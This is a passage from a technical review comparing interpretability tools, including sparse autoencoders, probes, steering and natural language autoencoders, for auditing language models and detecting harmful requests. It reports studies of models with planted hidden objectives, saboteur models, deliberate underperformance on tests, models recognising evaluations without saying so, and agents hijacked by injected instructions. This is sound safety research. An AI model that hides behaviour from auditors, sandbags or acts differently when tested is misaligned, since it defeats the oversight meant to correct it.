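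The choice of prompts probably also put the SAE at a disadvantage. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Fifty generic prompts are unlikely to trigger that behaviour, so the relevant features may never have been active. The tool that writes users' messages wrote some in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on the model. A fairer comparison would run the SAE on the same varied prompts as the best black-box tools.

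The budget wasn't quite equal either. The 25,000-token limit didn't include the tools' output, so the black-box tools could generate many extra prompts and answers without using up the agent's tokens. The benchmark also didn't count the computing power used to train the SAE. An auditor with a fixed amount of computing power might rank the tools differently.

Questioning a model isn't always the best method. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find from activations, since earlier work showed that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A fault that develops during ordinary training may be spread more widely, which would make the interpretability tools less useful than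 they appear on these benchmarks.

### Finding flaws in a dataset

SAEs have a better record at finding problems in data. Smith and colleagues found the misleading question marks in their dataset of harmful requests by looking for SAE features whose average activation differed most between the harmful and harmless examples. A feature for question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. The team also found that the groups differed in how often prompts ended in brackets.

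Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar reliance on punctuation by running an ordinary probe over other text, and Smith and colleagues think this would probably have worked on their data too. The SAE was faster to use once it was trained, but a team without one could have found the same flaw.

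Because the flaw is in the data, the SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed. A developer could check a dataset using a small open model with public SAEs before training a probe on a much larger model. The same approach should work with an ordinary probe.

SAEs and language models may find different things in the same data. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) applied both, without labels, to records of language models learning to play Diplomacy, a strategy game based on negotiation. The SAE found detailed patterns such as role-playing, broken output and switches between languages. A language model summarising the records found bugs in the game environment and changes in strategy. A developer who used only one method would have missed some of these findings. The strategic behaviour may matter more for safety, and the language model found it without an SAE.

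### What Anthropic uses in its audits

Anthropic has used several of these techniques to examine its models before release. In the Mythos example from the first section, the auditors already suspected that the model could recognise tests, so they could collect labelled examples for a probe. They used the probe to measure how common the problem was and steering to test its effect, but they did not need either technique to discover it.

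Anthropic's audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview also used a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), for open-ended searches. An NLA turns an activation into a written explanation, so the auditor doesn't have to interpret a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

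Anthropic has also tested whether its audits catch dangerous models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide their behaviour, though, and AuditBench shows how much harder an audit becomes when a model has been.

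### Natural language autoencoders

An NLA consists of two language models. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes an explanation of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. An SAE has the same goal, but it has to express each activation as a sum of features from a fixed list. An NLA can write anything, including relations such as "the user claims to be a doctor but probably isn't".

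Both models start as copies of the one under study. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training it to summarise the text that led to each activation, using examples written by Claude Opus 4.5. At this stage the NLA explains about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that allow a better reconstruction, raises this to 60 to 80%.

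The loss does not measure whether the explanations are true. They often contain invented details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions, although it does discuss his dynasty. A reconstructor can probably produce nearly the right activation from the wrong king's name, so training hardly penalises the mistake. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

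The explanations helped researchers trace why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. The researchers could check this finding in the data, which makes it much stronger evidence than the explanations alone.

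The researchers can also steer the model by editing an explanation. In one prompt, the model had to complete a rhyme and the explanation mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to match. They then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so the explanation described, though imprecisely, something that influences the output.

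An NLA can also indicate that a model recognises a test when the model doesn't say so. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that explanations mentioned an evaluation on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting tests to look more realistic lowered the rate, as expected if the measurement works. But the explanations may partly reflect how much a text resembles a benchmark, whether or not the model uses that information. Dubach notes that the explanations depend on the layer, and warns that rewarding models for harmless-looking explanations could teach them to satisfy the reader.

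The most relevant test for auditing reused the model from the first auditing game. Agents with an NLA found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than the baselines did. They could also succeed without access to the training data, which agents in earlier work had not managed. This is better evidence that reading activations helps than the original game, where searching the data could reveal much of the answer. However, the test covered only one planted objective and was run by the method's developers. An NLA also takes a lot of compute, because a language model as large as the target has to write several paragraphs to explain one token's activation.

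### Are single neurons already readable?

An auditor might not need to train anything if the model's neurons were easy to interpret. Neurons here are the hidden units of the MLP step, not the entries of the residual stream, which usually mean little on their own. Researchers developed SAEs largely because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay arguing that this impression was mostly wrong. His best-known example is a neuron in an older image model that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Researchers had treated it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata noticed that cat faces and car fronts both have a V shape, and that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

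In the usual pattern, which he calls "recursive generalisation", a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones. One language-model neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". The first and last seem unrelated unless one knows that "diy" connects them.

His figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. As quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, around 7% have two related functions and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's value.) He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but the companion paper with the technical details is not out yet.

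In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The model is the same, but the tools are better and the standard may be more lenient, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The comparison between 1.7% and 90% is even weaker, as thezvi points out.

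Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of "one job" is too loose and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. With enough effort, a person can find a common theme in almost any set of examples. A stricter test would use the proposed theme to predict the neuron's response to new text, including text that activates it only weakly.

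*DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a very small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet has an automatic interpretability score of 0.93. Another neuron responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A high score therefore can't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. These examples don't refute Cammarata, who expects larger models to have narrower neurons.

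Other work partly supports his view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing a model's computations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without specifying any behaviours in advance. Groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of being both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour on 10.3% of new prompts. Small groups of neurons therefore account for some behaviours, but the method found no such group for most prompts.

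Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an auditor could still miss a dangerous plan. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and about 47 billion pairs of them, far too many to inspect one by one. Cammarata argues that each neuron becomes easier to understand as researchers map the ones around it. An auditing game would test this well, because the auditor would have to find a planted problem by reading neurons, without knowing which combinations to look for.

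## How to run a fair comparison

Many of the results so far depended on a detail of the setup, such as which layer a vector acted on or how a probe combined tokens. A team planning its own comparison can settle most of these details in advance. Suppose the team runs an open model that sometimes helps with harmful requests, and it wants to detect those requests and reduce harmful answers. It is considering a linear probe and SAE features for detection, and dense steering and SAE steering for reducing harmful answers.

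### State both jobs in numbers

Detection and steering need separate tests, because Bajwa and Poesio's near-perfect deception detector barely changed the model's behavior when they steered with it. For detection, the team decides what counts as harmful, whether it must be flagged before the model answers, and how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. For steering, the team decides how much capability it will give up. If it makes these decisions after seeing the results, it may pick whichever measure favors the method it already liked.

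The test should also use the model the way its users do. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its programming. The steered model chose "yes" when asked in a multiple-choice question whether it authorised a more formal tone, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

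Testing only an agent's first step can miss poor results later. On Qwen3-8B, Cai and colleagues found that steering with a principal component beat prompting on the first tool-use decision (42.0% vs. 40.5%) but did worse on the follow-up (16.3% vs. 24.5%).

A team that wants fewer harmful answers should measure suppression directly. Pres and colleagues do this by tracking the model's log-likelihood for good and bad continuations separately. On the half of the examples where the unsteered model did worst, their steering vector against hallucination lowered the score of false continuations by 0.07 but raised the score of true ones by only 0.02, a difference that an average of the two would have hidden.

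### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Say one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the probe catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

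where $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, TPR is the recall and FPR is the false-positive rate. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47%, a case that *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also works through. At 0.01%, precision reaches 90%.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false when those requests are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors, which reads records of an agent's tool calls rather than its activations, had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. Changing the share of harmless sessions that looked suspicious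 moved this precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. A team's harmless test examples should therefore resemble its real traffic, and if the team doesn't know how rare harmful requests are, it should report precision for a range of rates.

Detectors are only comparable at the same false-alarm rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) sets all its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations before comparing them. The team has to choose each threshold on separate data, and confirming a low rate takes many harmless examples. Suppose it sets the threshold to the highest score among $m$ harmless examples. If 5% of all harmless requests scored above a given threshold, the chance that none of the $m$ examples did would be $0.95^m$, which first falls below 5% at $m = 59$. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives 59 as the minimum for confirming a 5% rate with 95% confidence. The same calculation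 gives 299 for a 1% rate and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The examples must be independent, so ten turns of one conversation don't count as ten examples. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate checks a harmless task ten times, and the errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

The same paper shows that a probe can have a high ranking score and still fail as an alarm. One probe for detecting agents that follow injected instructions had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. With so few cases, the true catch rate could be as high as about 8%, which would still be too low to be useful.

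### The same labels for every method

Every method should get the same labelled examples, unlike in Jørgensen and Hansen's study, where only the SAE had the forum tags. This includes labels used to choose features, steering strengths and thresholds, because using labels to choose the feature made the SAE a much better detector on AxBench.

A comparison at one fixed number of labels can favor either side, so the team should repeat it at several sizes, such as 10, 50, 150 and 1,000 examples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering methods this way on Gemma-2-9B. With only a few examples, difference in means reached a relatively large share of the effect it had with all 144, while ReFT-r1, LoRA and PSR needed more data to get close to their 144-example effects. But a method may reach a large share of its full-data effect and still have little effect,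 so the team should plot the scores as well as the shares.

For a rare behaviour, the number of positive examples matters most, so the team should report it separately. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that larger models needed fewer positive examples to train a reliable probe. A ranking of methods based on ten positive examples and an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore not hold for a much larger model.

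The comparison should also include a condition with no labels, where the team picks an SAE feature by its description. That feature should be compared with asking the model whether the request is harmful, which was a strong baseline in Tillman and Mossing's study.

### Baselines and controls

Prompting belongs in both tests, because a simple reminder made Llama safer than Assogba and colleagues' SAE defence did. For detection, the team also needs a classifier that uses only the text, because one based on word counts did about as well as the best-chosen SAE features on AxBench.

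In theory, the text classifier is a serious baseline because the model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain information about the request that the text lacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that a probe can only make that information easier to extract or reduce the compute needed to extract it. The comparison is fair if the classifier sees everything the model had seen when the probe read its activations.

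Random directions show how much of a steering effect would come from any disturbance to the model. Yang and colleagues build one by shuffling the labels before computing the difference in means. A team using this method should rescale the shuffled vector to the length of the real one, since shuffling tends to shorten it. In Luo and colleagues' main experiment, switching off 1,600 random SAE features made the model comply with 1.5% of harmful requests, against 21.9% for 1,600 selected features. The selected features therefore had a specific effect on refusal, even though switching off the random ones badly damaged the model's maths.

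Probes need their own control, because a probe can succeed by memorising labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

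| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

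In the team's data, the shortcut is more likely to be an example's source than a single word. If 80% of the prompts from one forum are harmful, a probe can score well by detecting the forum. The team can test for this by shuffling the labels *within* each source and training a second probe as a control. Each source keeps its share of harmful examples, so the source still predicts the label but nothing else does. If the real probe has an AUROC of 0.92 and the control probe 0.85, detecting sources could explain most of the real probe's performance.

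*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control to positions in a chain of reasoning instead of sources. Its probes beat their controls by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. But the probe isn't always the cause of a high control score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since the activations may also make them easy to learn.

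### Equal tuning, and a separate set to tune on

Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, because better tuning alone sharply raised LoRA's score on AxBench. The trials must also use different data from the final test, so that the team doesn't choose a setting that scored well on the test data by chance.

Suppose a steering method works equally well at 14 strengths, with a true score of 0.5 at each, and every measured score has a standard error of 0.1. Some scores will come out above 0.5 by chance and others below. If the team reports the highest, the expected result is

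$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,(0.5 + 0.1\,z_i)\Big] = 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1.70 = 0.67$$

where the $z_i$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and 1.70 is the average of the largest of 14 such draws. The inflation of 0.17 is more than twice the average gap between difference in means and SAEs on AxBench. A prompt with no strength to tune would get no such bonus. Trying five layers as well makes 70 settings and raises the inflation to 0.24.

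In practice, the errors aren't independent, because every strength is tested on the same prompts. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the inflation halves to about 0.09. The inflation also shrinks as the standard error does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each method's strength using the same English prompts they used for scoring, but they averaged over many concepts, so the bias is probably small.

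SAE features carry a larger risk because there are so many to choose from. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06, and the best of 16,000 independent useless detectors would score above 0.7. Real features overlap and many rarely fire, so the actual figure would be lower. The team still can't trust a feature's score on the examples used to find it.

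Choosing settings on one set and scoring them on another removes this bias. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) chooses the layers and the strength on validation questions, scores them on different questions, and repeats this over five random splits. Its best way of collecting activations still beat the baseline by 0.25 to 0.41, so tuning doesn't explain those gains. The validation set can be small. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), a search on 50 to 100 examples gave results comparable to a full search.

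The steering methods should also act at the same layer, since Luo and colleagues' SAE lost its advantage over the dense vector once both did. SAE probes and baseline probes should have equally good pooling, since giving the baselines attention pooling more than halved the number of SAE wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison.

### Testing on different data

A score on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one set of agent records and tested them on another. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, although one of these detectors reached 0.996 when they trained and tested it within the second set. The team running the comparison should therefore hold out whole sources, languages and types of disguise for testing. Kramár and colleagues made both their training data and the data they used to set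 thresholds different from the test data, so that the thresholds couldn't fit the test by accident.

Steering needs the same treatment, and its evaluation should cover more than the target behaviour. Yang and colleagues built their steering methods with English data, then tested them on Gemma-2-2B with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The next table shows how much each rating, on a scale from 0 to 2, changed from the unsteered model.

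| Method | Concept gained: English | Concept gained: other | Relevance lost: English | Relevance lost: other | Fluency lost: English | Fluency lost: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The two vectors induced the concept about as strongly in the other languages, but did roughly twice as much damage to the answers. If the test had measured only the concept, the vectors would have appeared to carry over perfectly.

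### Measuring side effects

Yang and colleagues also measured general knowledge, maths, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. PSR at every layer beats prompting on AxBench. On Gemma-2-9B it raised the concept rating by 1.30 but worsened eleven other measures by an average of 0.12, with each scaled to its range. On both models they tested, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had more side effects overall.

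That overall figure weights every measure equally. A team that cares more about maths than fluency could reach a different ranking, so it should set a limit for each measure before the test. Its measures should include refusals of harmless requests and accuracy on multi-step maths, which Luo and colleagues saw collapse while the text stayed coherent. It should then compare the methods at settings that reduce harmful answers by the same amount.

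*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering towards each of 67 behaviours affects the others, using about 128,000 answers per model. An LLM judge rates each answer on all 67 behaviours, which comes to more than 8 million ratings per model. The team can't run a check that large, so it should test only the few behaviours closest to its target. It also needs a second judge, because Luo and colleagues' two judges disagreed completely about the SAE edits on the 2B model.

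### A paired bootstrap

Suppose the team tests two steering methods on the same ten harmful prompts, where 1 means a safe answer.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is safe on 70% of the prompts and B on 30%, a difference of 0.4. To see how much this depends on the choice of prompts, the team draws ten prompts at random from the table, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. One draw might be prompts 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 10. A gives six safe answers on these and B gives three, so the difference is 0.3. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences run from 0.1 to 0.7.

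This bootstrap is paired, because each draw uses the same prompts for both methods. If the team drew separate prompts for A and B, the interval would widen to between 0.0 and 0.8, and it could no longer rule out a tie. With separate draws, B might get mostly easy prompts while A gets hard ones. Pairing removes that source of noise, as the variance of the difference shows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A - \bar B) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{n}$$

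Here both variances are 0.21. The covariance is positive, at 0.09, because the prompts that are easy for B are easy for A too. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.24/10} = 0.15$ with pairing and $\sqrt{0.42/10} = 0.20$ without it. If one method's success on a prompt were unrelated to the other's, the covariance would be zero and pairing wouldn't help.

Ten prompts are far too few for a real test. Even with 960 prompts, Luo and colleagues couldn't separate two methods whose rates of harmful answers differed by 1.5 percentage points, because the interval for the difference ran from −1.3 to 4.2 and so included zero. If the team collects several answers per prompt, it should resample whole prompts rather than individual answers, since answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

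The bootstrap over prompts doesn't measure random variation between training runs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a lot, so they trained many and kept the best. The team can do the same, but it has to give every method the same number of attempts and choose the best attempt using validation data.

### Counting the full cost

Running a linear probe takes very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading all layers of Gemma 3 27B uses about 377,000 operations per token. The model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 54 billion, which is about 140,000 times as many.

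The methods differ more in the compute they need for training. Suppose an SAE learns from the activations of 1 billion tokens, while a probe learns from 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each. The SAE then needs activations for 5,000 times as many tokens. It can serve many purposes, however, so the team may divide this total among them. If it covers 500 behaviours, each accounts for 2 million tokens, still ten times the probe's 200,000. A team that downloads a public SAE avoids this training but should still report the compute it took, because others may want to use the method on a model that has no SAE. The team should also report the cost of labelling the probe's examples and the extra tokens that prompting adds to each request.

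### Conditions for each kind of tool

In a discovery test, the auditors can't have labels for the problem, so the conditions must differ from this team's. The test must also give every tool equally varied prompts, which AuditBench didn't do for its SAE.

| | Detector | Steering method | Discovery tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Flag a known behaviour | Reduce a known behaviour | Find a planted fault the auditor doesn't know about |
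| Same for every method | Labels, pooling options, number of trials | Labels, layer, number of trials | Prompts, access to the model, time and computing power |
| Baselines | Text classifier, prompted model, probe on raw activations | Prompting, difference in means, trained vector | Varied questioning, search of the training data |
| Control | Labels shuffled within each source | Random direction of equal length | Models with no planted fault |
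| Test data | New sources and disguises, harmless lookalikes | Open-ended requests, new topics and languages | Several kinds of fault, some in models trained to hide them |
| Main score | Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, and precision at the expected base rate | Capability kept at an equal reduction in the behaviour | Share of faults found, and false accusations |
| Unit for the bootstrap | Request, or whole conversation | Prompt | Audited model |
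| Cost to report | Labels, training (including any SAE), cost per request | Labels, training (including any SAE), side effects | Training (including any SAE), computing power, reviewers' time |
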